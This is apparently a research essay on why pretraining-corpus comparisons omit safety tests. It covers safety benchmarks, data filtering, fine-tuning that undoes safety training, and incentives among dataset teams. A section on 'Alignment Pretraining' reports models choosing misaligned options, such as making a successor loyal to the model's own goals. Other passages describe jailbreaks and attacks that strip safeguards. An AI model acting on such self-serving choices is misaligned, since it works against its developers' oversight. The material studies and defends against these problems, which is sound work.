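The closest thing to an agreed safety score is a benchmark from MLCommons, an industry and research consortium. *AILuminate* (Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren, 2025), written with many co-authors from companies, universities and other organisations, introduced version 1.0. The benchmark tests a system with prompts in twelve categories of hazard, including violent crime, hate, privacy and self-harm. A set of evaluation models labels the answers, and the system gets a grade from Poor to Excellent for each category and overall.

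Agreeing on what to measure took a lot of work. According to *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025), the makers of version 0.5 of the benchmark found flaws in it that could give people a false sense of safety. More than 100 researchers and engineers then worked on fixing them for version 1.0.

MLCommons is still expanding the standard. It has published results for English and French and lists Chinese and Hindi as in development. It also has a draft benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, and aimed to finish version 1.0 in the first quarter of 2026. The draft results, published in *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, don't name the systems tested, none of which got an Excellent grade. Stanford HAI reported that safety performance dropped for every model tested when the prompts were adversarial.

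AILuminate shows that a large group can agree on categories, a judge and even an overall grade. But MLCommons designed it for finished assistants. A team could lightly tune its ablation models before testing them, but the grades are broad, and models that small might all get the same grade. AILuminate also covers only part of the table at the start of this section. For example, it doesn't test whether an agent deceives its user.

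### How the weights pick the winner

Even with perfect tests, someone who wants a single ranking has to decide how much each target counts. The invented example below compares three corpora on two safety results, where lower is better for both.

| Corpus | Toxic continuations | Correct answers on hazardous biology |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 40% |
| B | 4% | 34% |
| C | 7% | 30% |

To combine these, a team could rescale each column so that the best corpus gets 1 and the worst gets 0. On toxicity, A gets 1, B gets (7 − 4) / (7 − 2) = 0.6, and C gets 0. On biology, A gets 0, B gets (40 − 34) / (40 − 30) = 0.6, and C gets 1. If toxicity has weight w and biology has weight 1 − w, the totals are

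A = w, B = 0.6, C = 1 − w

So A ranks first if w is above 0.6, B if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and C if it is below 0.4. The same measurements can put any of the three corpora first, depending on w.

Rescaling also lets a corpus that nobody would use change the winner. Suppose the weights are equal, so B wins with 0.6 against 0.5 for the others. Then somebody enters corpus D, with 17% toxic continuations and 40% on biology. The toxicity column now runs from 2% to 17%, which shrinks the gaps between A, B and C. Their toxicity scores become 1, 0.87 and 0.67, and their totals become 0.5, 0.73 and 0.83, so C overtakes B. Fixed reference points, like CORE's guessing levels, would prevent this, but someone would have to choose them.

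### Does disagreement justify reporting nothing?

Capability researchers face the same choices and make them anyway. CORE weights its tasks equally. Capability concepts are also disputed. Desai and colleagues found that knowledge tests agree with reasoning tests about as well as with other knowledge tests, so it isn't clear that the two kinds of test measure different things. Capability results can also conflict. Longpre's mildest quality filter improved answers to biomedical questions by 6.1 but worsened answers to questions about books by 2.2.

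Safety tests often rank models differently, so the weights given to each test can decide the overall result. This is less of a problem for capability, where the tests mostly give similar rankings, so most reasonable weights put models in roughly the same order and there is little reason to argue about them. The difference is a good reason not to build a safety version of CORE yet, and not to add a safety term to the existing one. A team that did either would be making a value judgment for everyone else, and entrants could then game the measure it chose.

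Disagreement about how to weight safety results isn't a good reason to leave them out of the table. Readers can use the three-corpus example without weights. A company making a children's app can choose A, and one that worries about bioweapons can choose C. Sometimes the weights don't affect the choice. A is better than D on toxicity and equal on biology, so nobody who cares about both results should prefer D. Such clear cases become rare as more results are added. If seven results were independent of one another, one corpus would beat the other on all seven in only 1 pair in 64. But a developer who must choose is still better off knowing the tradeoffs.

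Researchers already report results this way when they want to. Longpre's team put toxic generation and toxicity recognition side by side, along with separate results for question answering, and let readers decide. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, compared methods for tracing a model's behavior back to particular training examples. Their public leaderboard has separate tasks for choosing pretraining data, which they score on seven capability benchmarks, and for finding toxic or biased examples. No method won everywhere, and they published the leaderboard without declaring an overall winner. (The toxicity task tests whether a method can find a few unsafe examples among thousands of harmless ones, and doesn't measure how toxic a model becomes.)

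A better argument for not reporting safety results is that some of them could mislead developers. If Li and colleagues are right, developers who used base-model toxicity to choose corpora would pick ones that make worse assistants. But a team can address this by giving each model the same light tuning and reporting its toxicity rate before and after. Omitting the pre-tuning rate wouldn't prevent the mistake, because developers who filter out toxic text already assume that less of it is better.

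FineWeb, Dolma and DataDecide all leave safety outcomes out of their ablations, and disagreement about which outcomes to measure is probably not the main reason. If it were, different teams would probably compare their candidate corpora on different outcomes, such as toxicity, bias or privacy.

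## Whether safety can be left to later training

A more convincing reason to leave safety out of data ablations is that it may not matter at that stage. Almost nobody uses a base model directly. The public uses an assistant, which learns to refuse harmful requests in post-training. If post-training makes models from any reasonable corpus about equally safe, then a safety score from an ablation can't help a team choose between corpora. The team should then choose the corpus that produces the most capable model and work on safety afterward. Mistakes are also easier to correct at that point, because repeating a round of safety tuning takes far less compute than pretraining again on different text.

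This argument would justify capability-only scoring even if safety tests were free and everyone agreed on what to measure. But it holds only if post-training permanently removes the differences that corpora cause between models. For some kinds of harm those differences return, and dangerous knowledge is hard to remove in the first place.

### How Reflection AI divides the work

Most production systems still rely on safety training that comes after pretraining, according to *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*. Reflection AI's Beam is a well-documented example. The company filtered out sexual content and personal data, and it removed duplicates partly to reduce memorisation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes these steps but mentions no test of whether they made the model safer. The company measured safety at the end, on the assistant.

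To teach safety, Reflection AI trained a second copy of the pretrained model as a specialist. Another model, with the company's safety policy in its prompt, wrote answers to harmful and harmless requests, and a judge model discarded the bad answers. The specialist learned from the remaining answers without seeing the policy, so it had to reason about safety itself. The company then trained the specialist with reinforcement learning, using five harmful requests for every harmless one and rewarding it for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Finally, the company trained a single model to imitate this specialist and another that was better at coding and other tasks.

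Reinforcement learning raised the specialist's refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% and cut its compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. The merger then reversed more than half of the first change and most of the second. If post-training alone can shift safety scores this much, it could easily hide a small effect of the pretraining corpus.

The base model matters too, though. In early versions, the same safety training led to 48.7% fewer refusals of harmless requests in a model with 501 billion parameters than in one with 100 billion, with slightly worse results on harmful requests. The difference came from size, not data, but it shows that identical post-training can have different results on different base models. Reflection AI could have checked for such effects by adding a refusal test to its existing process. It periodically bundled many proposed changes to its pretraining recipe, including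 data changes, trained a larger test model with them, and looked at how they affected midtraining and post-training.

### Differences that safety tuning hides

*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary corpus with one redesigned for safety. The researchers scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 and kept those that scored 0. A language model rewrote pages that scored 1 to 3 to explain why the content was harmful. The model also turned the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and then turned those conversations into short educational texts about ethics.

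The team also scattered a warning tag through harmful passages, which let them generate text with a method they call SafeBeam. The model writes several candidate continuations at once, and at each step the software drops the half that the tag is most likely to follow.

They trained models of 1.7 billion parameters and measured the attack success rate at three points, the last after fine-tuning on grade-school math problems unrelated to safety.

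| Stage | Ordinary corpus | Safety corpus | Safety corpus with SafeBeam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44.1% | 28.8% | 11.6% |
| After safety tuning | 1.6% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| After further tuning on math | 38.8% | 23.0% | 8.3% |

Safety tuning hid the effect of the pretraining corpus without removing it. The model trained on the redesigned corpus was safer than the one trained on ordinary web text by 15.3 points before safety tuning, but by only 0.9 points after it. At that stage even the web-text model almost never complied with a harmful request, which on its own would be strong evidence for leaving safety until later. After a little math training, however, the gap was 15.8 points.

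One explanation, from earlier work that Maini's team cites, is that safety tuning mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Later training that changes how replies begin could then undo the safety tuning. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) argues more broadly that safety training confined to post-training may change what a model does without much changing what it can do.

Changing the text accounts for only about half of the headline result of *Safety Pretraining*, a fall in attack success from 38.8% to about 8%. The rest comes from SafeBeam, which the developer has to run whenever the model generates text. SafeBeam does depend on the corpus, because the model has to learn the tag. When the team introduced the tag only during fine-tuning, attack success was around 30%. The refusal conversations are also much like post-training data moved to an earlier stage, so the experiment doesn't compare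 two ordinary web corpora.

How much the math result matters depends on who will train the model further. A company that keeps its model private and never fine-tunes it again could reasonably care only about the results straight after safety tuning. The result matters more for FineWeb, Dolma and DCLM, which are public corpora that anyone can use, including people who build open models that others will fine-tune.

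The damage also varies between models. In *DataShield* (2026), fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions, caused no obvious loss of safety in Llama 3 but a severe loss in Qwen2.5. These models differ in both pretraining and post-training, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two protected Llama.

### Filters that make assistants less safe

Maini and colleagues also tried the simplest approach, training only on the pages that scored 0. After safety tuning and the math problems, this model complied with 43.8% of harmful requests, compared with 38.8% for the model trained on raw text. The team suggests that a model that has never seen harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. Adding the rewritten pages lowered the rate to 33.6%, the refusal conversations lowered it to 25.1%, and the ethics texts lowered it to 23.0%.

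O'Brien and colleagues ran further attacks on these models and found that the filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones. These results resemble Li's, in which including some 4chan posts in the corpus made the model less toxic after detoxification.

These findings are evidence that filtering for safety is unreliable, and someone could cite them to argue for leaving safety to post-training. But if removing harmful pages makes the finished assistant less safe, then the corpus affects the assistant's safety, and a team that filters has reason to test the finished assistant for it.

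*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* has similar results. It uses the same interventions and the same size of model, with 600 billion training tokens. Each model trains only on safe pages until the rewritten pages and refusals are added, which happens at the start, after 20% of the tokens, after 60%, or never. With ordinary text generation, the models that got them after 20% or 60% were the safest, both as base models and after instruction tuning, and the model that never got them was the least safe base model. After the math problems, starting early worked better, and starting after 20% worked best. With SafeBeam, starting at the beginning worked best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the warning tag means.

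The timing affected capability scores differently. The average over seven benchmarks was 37.2% when the safety data was included from the beginning, 36.7% when it was included from the 20% mark, 35.6% from the 60% mark and 36.1% when it was never included. A team that looked only at these scores would prefer the model that never saw the safety data to the one that saw it from the 60% mark, even though the differences may be noise.

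The models that started earlier also saw more safety data in total, so the experiment can't fully separate timing from quantity. The paper responds that more safety data didn't consistently make models safer. That's reasonable, and it suggests that a developer can wait until well into pretraining to add safety data, though it doesn't support waiting until pretraining is over, since even the model that started 60% of the way through had 240 billion tokens left.

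### Fine-tuning and the benefits of a cleaner dataset

The strongest evidence that later training reduces the benefits of a clean dataset comes from image generators. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained versions of the same model on about eight million captioned images each, varying the unsafe share from 0 to 9.6%. They then gave each model 10,000 prompts, nine-tenths of them designed to elicit unsafe images. The rate of unsafe outputs rose from 16.6% for the model trained on no unsafe images to 26.4% for the model trained on the highest share. A second training seed gave nearly the same rates.

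Standard measures of image quality hardly differed between the models, so a team choosing its dataset by quality would have had no reason to prefer the clean one. A safety test with ordinary prompts wouldn't have helped either, because all the models produced unsafe images about 1% of the time. Their rates differed only when the prompts were meant to elicit unsafe images.

Friedrich and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on a small set of attractive pictures that four classifiers had all rated as safe. Every model became less safe. The cleanest model got worse by 8.7 points, reaching 25.3%, about where a model trained on 5% unsafe images had been before fine-tuning. The team suspects that the new pictures made the models better at producing realistic images in general, including unsafe ones.

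This is a bigger problem for a developer who hopes a clean dataset will keep a model safe than for someone comparing datasets. Fine-tuning narrowed the gap between the cleanest and least clean models from 9.8 points to 6.9, about 70% of its original size. The models stayed in the same order, so a test before fine-tuning would have picked the right dataset. Still, the fine-tuning wasn't safety training, and language models might behave differently.

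### Dangerous knowledge

O'Brien's team trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, mostly from a deduplicated version of the DCLM corpus. Their stronger filter removed every document with at least two terms from a list related to dangerous biology. This cut about 8% of the documents in the main corpus, and the team repeated some of the remaining text to keep the amount of training the same.

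The researchers measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on biology relevant to weapons. A model can score 46% on this test by always choosing the longest answer, so they made two harder versions. One leaves out questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. The other scores each answer separately, so that the model can't compare them. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. They did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

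One study compared filtering pretraining data with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activations when dangerous topics come up. The two worked about equally well at first. But fine-tuning the models on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking and didn't change the filtered models' scores.

The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by training them on relevant papers. The models remained substantially resistant to this training for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas attackers can usually undo post-training safeguards within several hundred steps.

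A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt, and none of the defences withstood a combination of fine-tuning and prompts that contained the answer. An attacker could also train the model for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think collecting good material would be harder, because WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

The case for waiting is weak for this kind of harm. Post-training can suppress dangerous knowledge, but a small amount of harmless fine-tuning may bring it back. A developer who notices the problem late and wants a more durable fix has to pretrain again without the relevant text. For models of this size, that takes about 20,000 H100-hours, or $50,000 to $138,000 at the prices used earlier. For a model like Beam, it takes weeks on thousands of chips.

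A small ablation model may have learned too little for tests on it to give an early warning. O'Brien's team trained even a 6.9-billion-parameter unfiltered model only until it passed 50% on the standard test, which isn't far above the score from always picking the longest answer.

### Text about AI

The corpus may also affect how an assistant behaves when its own interests seem to be at stake. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on four versions of a corpus. One was unchanged, and one had most text about AI removed. The other two each had about 1% extra synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one version and well in the other. They tested the models on 4,174 scenarios with two options each. In one scenario, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal to either the developers' goals or the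 model's own.

For about two-thirds of the scenarios, the team had written training documents about similar situations. The rest were new to the models. This is how often each base model chose the misaligned option:

| Corpus | Scenarios like those in the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
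| Extra text about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The researchers then gave all four models the same post-training, with 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They also added an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. On scenarios like those in the added documents, the model trained on the unchanged corpus still chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained with extra text about well-behaved AI.

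The base-model test correctly identified the best corpus but not the worst. After post-training, the model trained on more text about badly behaved AI did better than the one trained on the unchanged corpus.

A team scoring on capability alone would have rejected the best corpus. After post-training, the model trained on it averaged 45% on seven capability benchmarks, compared with 49% for the model trained on the unchanged corpus, and it scored 11 points lower on both ARC Easy and PIQA. Tice and colleagues note that DCLM had already been tuned on several of these benchmarks, so almost any addition might lower the scores. With one training run per corpus, some of the difference could also be chance.

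The experiment is a rather easy test for the corpus to pass, because the post-training safety examples dealt mainly with toxic output and dangerous requests, not deception or power-seeking. A developer who trained directly against deception and power-seeking might close the gap. The team also didn't use reinforcement learning, which Reflection AI and other large developers rely on. The test involved choosing between two written options, which is much easier than behaving well through a long task.

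One of their results also supports leaving this problem until late in training. When the team added the text about well-behaved AI only in an extra billion tokens at the end of pretraining, the post-trained model chose the misaligned option 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the text was there throughout. Adding it late required less than a tenth as much synthetic text and reduced capability less. So a developer could choose its main corpus for capability, add this material near the end, and test its effect then.

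### Which safety tests belong in an ablation

Hazardous knowledge has the strongest claim, provided the test models are large enough to have any, because the team can't easily remove it later.

For any corpus that might go into an open model, it is also worth testing whether models trained on it comply with harmful requests. Straight after safety tuning, models trained on nearly any corpus may refuse perfectly, so a more informative test gives each model the same light safety tuning, then fine-tunes it briefly on something harmless such as math before sending the harmful requests. In *Safety Pretraining*, asking the base models to complete harmful text showed almost the same gap between the corpora. If that holds more widely, teams could skip the tuning.

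The case for measuring base-model toxicity is weaker, since Li's results suggest that this measure can favor the wrong corpus. Testing for misaligned tendencies is probably more useful near the end of pretraining than for every web filter. None of these experiments measures privacy leaks or social bias separately, so it's unclear whether developers can leave those until later.

A larger gap in the evidence is that these experiments test deliberate changes to the training data, such as rewriting harmful pages, removing text about a field of biology, or adding millions of documents about AI. A team building a general corpus is usually choosing between deduplication methods or quality thresholds, which may have much smaller effects. Longpre's team found that ordinary quality filters made base models more toxic, but didn't check whether the increase remained after safety training.

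The 75 finished DataDecide models could be used to test this directly. Researchers could give them all the same safety tuning, which would take roughly 50 H100-hours, then fine-tune them on math and compare how often they comply with harmful requests. If compliance rates were about the same across the 25 corpora, developers would have good grounds for leaving refusals to post-training when they make ordinary data choices.

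## Competition, credit and who benefits from a safety score

A team that releases a pretraining corpus usually gives it away. In return, the team gets citations, downloads, and the influence that comes from others training models on its data. To earn these, it has to persuade people to switch from the corpus they already use, and the quickest way is to beat that corpus on a score they already trust.

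The abstracts for FineWeb and DCLM both promote the datasets on model performance, and neither mentions toxicity, bias or any other harm. Penedo and colleagues introduce FineWeb as a dataset that "produces better-performing LLMs than other open pretraining datasets". *DataComp-LM* reports that a seven-billion-parameter model trained on the organisers' own corpus scored 64% on MMLU, 6.6 points above MAP-Neo, the previous best model with open training data, while using 40% less compute.

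Competition also affected how FineWeb's makers spent their time. After deduplication, their corpus performed as well as RefinedWeb, an earlier open dataset, but the much older C4 was still ahead on HellaSwag. Penedo's team went through C4's filters to find a way to match or beat it. The most effective filter, which drops lines that don't end in punctuation, removed about 30% of the tokens, so the team adopted C4's other rules and added three of its own. This put FineWeb ahead while removing less text. If a rival corpus had produced less toxic models, the team wouldn't have searched like this, because the comparison didn't include toxicity.

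Researchers also have motives other than credit. Penedo's team wanted to narrow the gap between what companies and the public know about training data, and the DCLM organisers wanted fairer comparisons between datasets. Researchers with generous motives like these still need others to notice their work.

### Who pays for a safety test

At the prices used earlier, a group that trains ten small models would spend about $500 on computing for safety tests and $16,000 on an engineer's time. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 50 other groups are considering using its corpus and that a table of safety results would be worth $1,000 to each. The table would be worth $50,000 to them and cost $16,500 to make, so somebody should make it, but the group that pays for it would receive none of that value. People who later use the finished models may also benefit, and they have even less influence over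 what the group does.

Capability scores help outsiders too, so this can't be the whole explanation. But a team that reports a good capability score also benefits, because the score attracts people to its corpus. A low toxicity rate could attract people too if they compared corpora on toxicity, but they can't do that until several teams publish their rates. Readers have no other rates to compare with the first team's, so a report that 4% of its model's continuations are toxic may sound bad even if every rival's rate is 6%.

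In theory, withholding a score should also look bad. Suppose five corpora have toxic rates of 2%, 3%, 4%, 5% and 6%, and readers know that all five teams have run the test. Readers assume that a team that hasn't published has the average rate, 4%, so the teams with 2% and 3% publish. The remaining three rates average 5%, so the team with 4% publishes too. The last two average 5.5%, so the team with 5% publishes, and readers can tell that the remaining corpus has the highest rate.

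This argument fails if readers think a silent team probably never ran the test. Readers can then infer very little from silence, and a team with a rate of 5% or 6% can only lose by publishing. Dataset releases are roughly in this situation now. A team can also avoid having to decide whether to publish by not running the test at all.

### When only one task earns a reward

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed a related problem, in which a worker has several tasks and the employer can measure some much better than others. For example, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may spend more time on what the test covers and less on encouraging curiosity or teaching clear writing, which it doesn't measure.

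A small example shows how this works. A dataset team spends c weeks on improving capability scores and s weeks on safety. One more week of each kind of work is worth this much to the team:

capability: 6 + r − c − s/2

safety: 6 + q − s − c/2

The 6 is the value of the work for its own sake, such as curiosity or professional pride. This value falls as the team does more work of the same kind. More work of the other kind also lowers it, but at half the rate, because the same people do both. The outside reward is r for a week of capability work and q for a week of safety work. The team adds weeks until another week of either kind is worth nothing, so both expressions equal zero.

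| Reward for capability (r) | Reward for safety (q) | Weeks on capability | Weeks on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 8 | 2 |
| 6 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |

With no outside rewards, the team splits its time equally between safety and capability. A reward of 3 for capability halves the time it spends on safety, and a reward of 6 ends the safety work. The team still cares about safety as much as before, but it shifts its time to capability work because that now brings a larger reward.

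The effect depends on the two tasks competing for time. If we remove the c/2 from the second expression, the team spends six weeks on safety no matter how large the reward for capability is.

Holmström and Milgrom's full model also includes the worker's dislike of risk, which makes it expensive for an employer to base pay on a noisy measure. They conclude that an employer who can't measure an important task may do better to weaken the reward for the task that can be measured, or to pay a fixed wage. In the example, raising r from 0 to 3 gains four weeks of capability work and loses two of safety work. This makes users worse off if they value a week of safety work more than twice as much as a week of capability work.

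The most important difference between dataset research and this model is that some safety outcomes can be measured. Holmström and Milgrom's employer holds back the reward for a task because the measure is poor, but a toxicity test is often good enough to detect a large difference between corpora. The last row of the table is therefore a real option for toxicity, if anyone offers the reward. The original model fits better for outcomes such as an agent's willingness to deceive its user, which small base models can't show.

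Pretraining data research also has no single employer. Reviewers, downloaders, managers and funders each supply part of the reward, and none of them can reduce the weight on capability for everyone. In the model, the worker's effort is hidden, but anyone can see that a dataset paper has no toxicity column. Readers who want one can complain, so those who don't are tolerating the omission.

Safety testing competes with data filtering much more for engineers' time than for chips. Safety tests need little computing compared with pretraining, so they displace few training runs. But an engineer who spends four weeks on them has four fewer weeks to work on the next filter.

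### What model developers report

The best evidence on these incentives comes from developers of models, not of datasets. Reuel and colleagues collected 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored each for detail in seven categories of social impact:

- **0** means the report has no evaluation.
- **1** means a vague mention, such as a statement that the model can be biased.
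- **2** means concrete results, but little about how the evaluators got them.
- **3** means enough detail to understand the evaluation properly.

When two annotators independently scored the same 390 items, they agreed exactly on 85%.

Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' averaged 2.64. The gap remained large in six of the seven categories after adjusting statistically for the year, the type of organisation and whether the model was open. The exception was the working conditions of data labellers and content moderators, which hardly anyone reports on.

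The gap between developers' and outsiders' scores probably exaggerates how much more careful outsiders are. A model release counts as a zero if it leaves out bias, but an outside study was usually included because it evaluated something. Developers score low mostly because their releases don't mention bias. Only 61 of the 186 did, and by the study's figures those 61 averaged about 2.1 on it. Developers who do report on bias usually give real results, which fits the idea that their main decision is whether to publish anything.

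The study also found that reporting had declined. These yearly averages for reports at release combine its quarterly figures. Sensitive content includes hate speech and other toxic output.

| Year | Releases | Bias | Sensitive content | Privacy | Environmental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
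| 2025, first three quarters | 47 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

New developers who never reported much may account for some of the decline in bias reporting, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines within individual companies. Meta reported on bias in detail for OPT and its first two Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent release, and Google and Anthropic showed similar trends. The decline has also been uneven, with the average score for bias reporting rising from 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the third, though only 11 models came out in that quarter.

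The fall in environmental reporting is especially useful evidence about incentives because difficulty can't fully explain it. Developers had already shown that they could estimate energy use and emissions.

Developers sometimes publish evaluation results long after releasing a model. OpenAI's fairness results for GPT-3.5 appeared a year and a half after the model did, when many people had already decided whether to use it. A late safety result for a corpus would likewise come after many people had decided whether to train on it, and anyone who wanted to switch would have to pretrain again.

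### What people in the field say

Reuel and colleagues also interviewed ten people about why reporting looks like this. One, who works on model design at a company, said that evaluations often happen only when they help a product gain users, affect business results or are required by regulation. Another company employee cited compliance and reducing risk as reasons. A third said that companies publish nothing about the environment because they don't want to look bad. The model designer also said that bias gets reasonable attention but that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay."

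Toxicity is a partial exception, since sensitive content was the category that developers and outsiders covered most consistently. An academic interviewee said that companies worry about their reputations and already consider toxicity when managing risk, while bias is less closely tied to reputation. Other interviewees gave more practical reasons for the gaps in coverage. One from a non-profit said there weren't enough researchers to do the work, and a company evaluator said that designing new evaluation methods took an enormous amount of time.

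These interviews help explain the figures but are weak evidence on how common each motive is. Of the ten people interviewed, five worked at companies, two at non-profits, and three were from universities or civil society. The researchers found them through their own contacts and then through referrals. The interview guide also called for showing people the charts before asking them why the trends were happening, which may have encouraged them to look for a tidy explanation.

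Applying these findings to dataset curators is an inference, because the study covers model developers and social impact, and its categories leave out hazardous knowledge. Some of the incentives should be weaker for curators. A company whose chatbot insults a customer gets bad press, but few journalists would trace the insult back to a web corpus. The concern for reputation that leads companies to test for toxicity may therefore hardly affect curators. Adoption probably matters at least as much to curators as to developers, since a free corpus succeeds only if people use it.

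The study covers models from two organisations that also release corpora. Hugging Face, which made FineWeb, averaged 0.43 across all seven categories for its five model releases, and Ai2, which made Dolma, averaged 0.60 for six. Google averaged 1.30 and Meta 1.18. Being open about data doesn't seem to make an organisation report more on harm. Across the study, open models came with more detail on financial costs and probably on environmental impact, but not clearly more on bias or sensitive content.

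### Evidence from dataset teams

DCLM's leaderboard rules are the most direct evidence about curators' incentives. Entrants must document their method, release the dataset or the code that makes it (or have their entry marked on the leaderboard), tokenise text with the organisers' script, leave the training and evaluation code unchanged, and not train on the test questions. The organisers don't ask for any safety result beyond what the standard 53 tasks include.

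The ban on changing the evaluation code keeps the contest fair, but it also stops entrants from adding a toxicity test to the official results. They could include one in the documentation, where it wouldn't affect the ranking. The organisers do ask entrants to report any overlap with the test questions, so they are willing to ask for more than a score when they think the result depends on it.

*DataComp-LM* also states its priorities explicitly, which is rare. Its review of earlier work separates data selection methods meant to improve performance from those with other goals, such as removing toxic or private text. It calls the second group "less relevant to this work", though important in practice. The organisers say they hope others will use their raw web text to develop better safety filters. They may well mean it, but the $16,500 example would also lead us to expect them to hope that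 someone else will do the work.

Standard documentation doesn't fill the gap. The paper includes a datasheet, a long list of questions that dataset makers answer about their data. In it, the organisers acknowledge that the text could offend people, identify them or reveal sensitive facts about them. One question covers how the dataset's composition might affect future uses, but none requires the makers to measure the safety of a model trained on it.

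It's harder to tell what reviewers and funders want. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, accepted both the FineWeb and DCLM papers in 2024, so its reviewers evidently didn't consider a safety ablation essential. Hugging Face funded FineWeb itself, so no outside funder could have required one. DCLM's funders included the US National Science Foundation, several universities and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that also supports work on AI safety. Nothing in the DCLM paper suggests that any of them required safety scores. They may not have cared about the scores, or nobody may have thought to ask for them.

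### Bad results that teams published anyway

If fear of a bad result were the main obstacle, teams would hide the ones they had. Some don't. *DataComp-LM* compares its final model with three others of similar size on five tests related to safety. These are four of the results:

| Model | Recognising toxic comments (higher is better) | Toxic continuations (lower is better) | BBQ (higher is better) | WinoGender (higher is better) |
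|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM's model | 0.53 | 0.07 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.74 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.48 |

The DCLM paper plainly reports that its model was the worst of the four at recognising toxic comments. This doesn't seem to have deterred others from using the work. A later version of the paper lists three well-known projects, including Ai2's OLMo 2, that built on DCLM's benchmark or methods. But the bad news was mild and appeared near the end of a long appendix, and the model also had the lowest rate of toxic continuations, which most readers would care about more.

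Penedo and colleagues also warn in FineWeb's documentation that a significant number of the remaining documents could count as toxic or harmful. They didn't have to compare FineWeb with its rivals on this, and because the warning applies to almost any web corpus, it gives nobody a reason to choose a different one.

Safety researchers publish more damaging results about their own methods than corpus developers do. *Safety Pretraining* reported that training only on its safest pages made the finished assistant comply with more harmful requests. A surprising failure like this earns credit in a safety paper, but it is a drawback in a paper meant to get people to use a corpus.

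### Habit and inherited code

A simpler explanation is that teams copy earlier teams. Soldaini's team preferred tests that previous papers had used, and a new corpus can be compared with older ones only if it has scores on the same tests. This practice could continue even if nobody worried about credit. Capability tests also come ready to run in the standard evaluation software, while someone has to set up a toxicity judge.

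But teams inherit safety measures in the same way. DCLM's 53 tasks, built on the existing evaluation package LLM Foundry, include BBQ, WinoGender and a test of recognising personal data. FineWeb and DCLM both followed RefinedWeb in blocking web addresses from a public list of adult sites. So habit can explain why a practice persists, but not why capability tests became standard. Competition for a shared score is a plausible reason they did.

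DCLM also offers a rough way to separate the two explanations. BBQ counts towards EXTENDED, so the organisers must have had a BBQ score for every baseline with an EXTENDED score. Yet they discuss bias only for the final model, while they compare the baselines at length on CORE, EXTENDED and MMLU. Missing software can't be the reason, because the tests had already run. The organisers may have thought that BBQ scores from small models were too noisy to interpret, or they may not have looked at them.

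## Proposals for a cheap standard safety suite

A standard safety suite is a fixed set of safety tests that every team runs in the same way on every model it compares. If one command produced both a CORE score and the safety results, dataset teams would need much less engineering time, and readers could compare results from rival corpora. MLCommons has built such a suite for finished assistants. There doesn't seem to be one for the small base models used in data ablations, but researchers have already proposed or built most of the parts.

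Maini and colleagues have come closest to a standard suite. Alongside their redesigned corpus, they proposed a standard safety report for dataset releases and published safety tests for base models. The appendix to *DataComp-LM* also sets a precedent by combining five existing tests, though only for finished models. The table outlines a possible suite.

| Test | Models tested | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
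| Corpus scan | None | Share of documents at each level of harm | Proposed as a standard in 2025 |
| Paired endings | All base models | Share of pairs where the unsafe ending is more probable | Illustration, modelled on existing two-option tests |
| Sampled continuations | All base models | Share that a judge labels harmful | Built, in several versions |
| Hazardous knowledge | Base models that can beat chance | Accuracy next to accuracy on ordinary biology | Built, but not as part of a suite |
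| Light post-training | Finalists only | Compliance with harmful and harmless requests | Built for safety research; limiting it to finalists is an illustration |

### Scanning the corpus

Maini's team calls its standard report a Data Safety Report Card. A classifier scores a sample of documents from 0 to 5, and the card shows the share that gets each score. Mild swearing scores 1, stereotypes about a social group 3, and hate speech 5. The card also shows the number of phrases per million tokens in various categories of harm. The team has released a classifier, but its project page lists the report cards as still to come.

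Sampling error is easy to control. *Llama 2* (2023) reports a simpler scan in which about 0.2% of English documents got a toxicity score of 0.5 or more, and a sample of 100,000 documents would estimate a share that small to within 0.03 percentage points. The classifier's mistakes are a bigger problem. Suppose, to use invented rates, that it catches 90% of harmful documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If 0.2% of the corpus is harmful, the scan flags

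0.002 × 0.9 + 0.998 × 0.01 ≈ 1.18%

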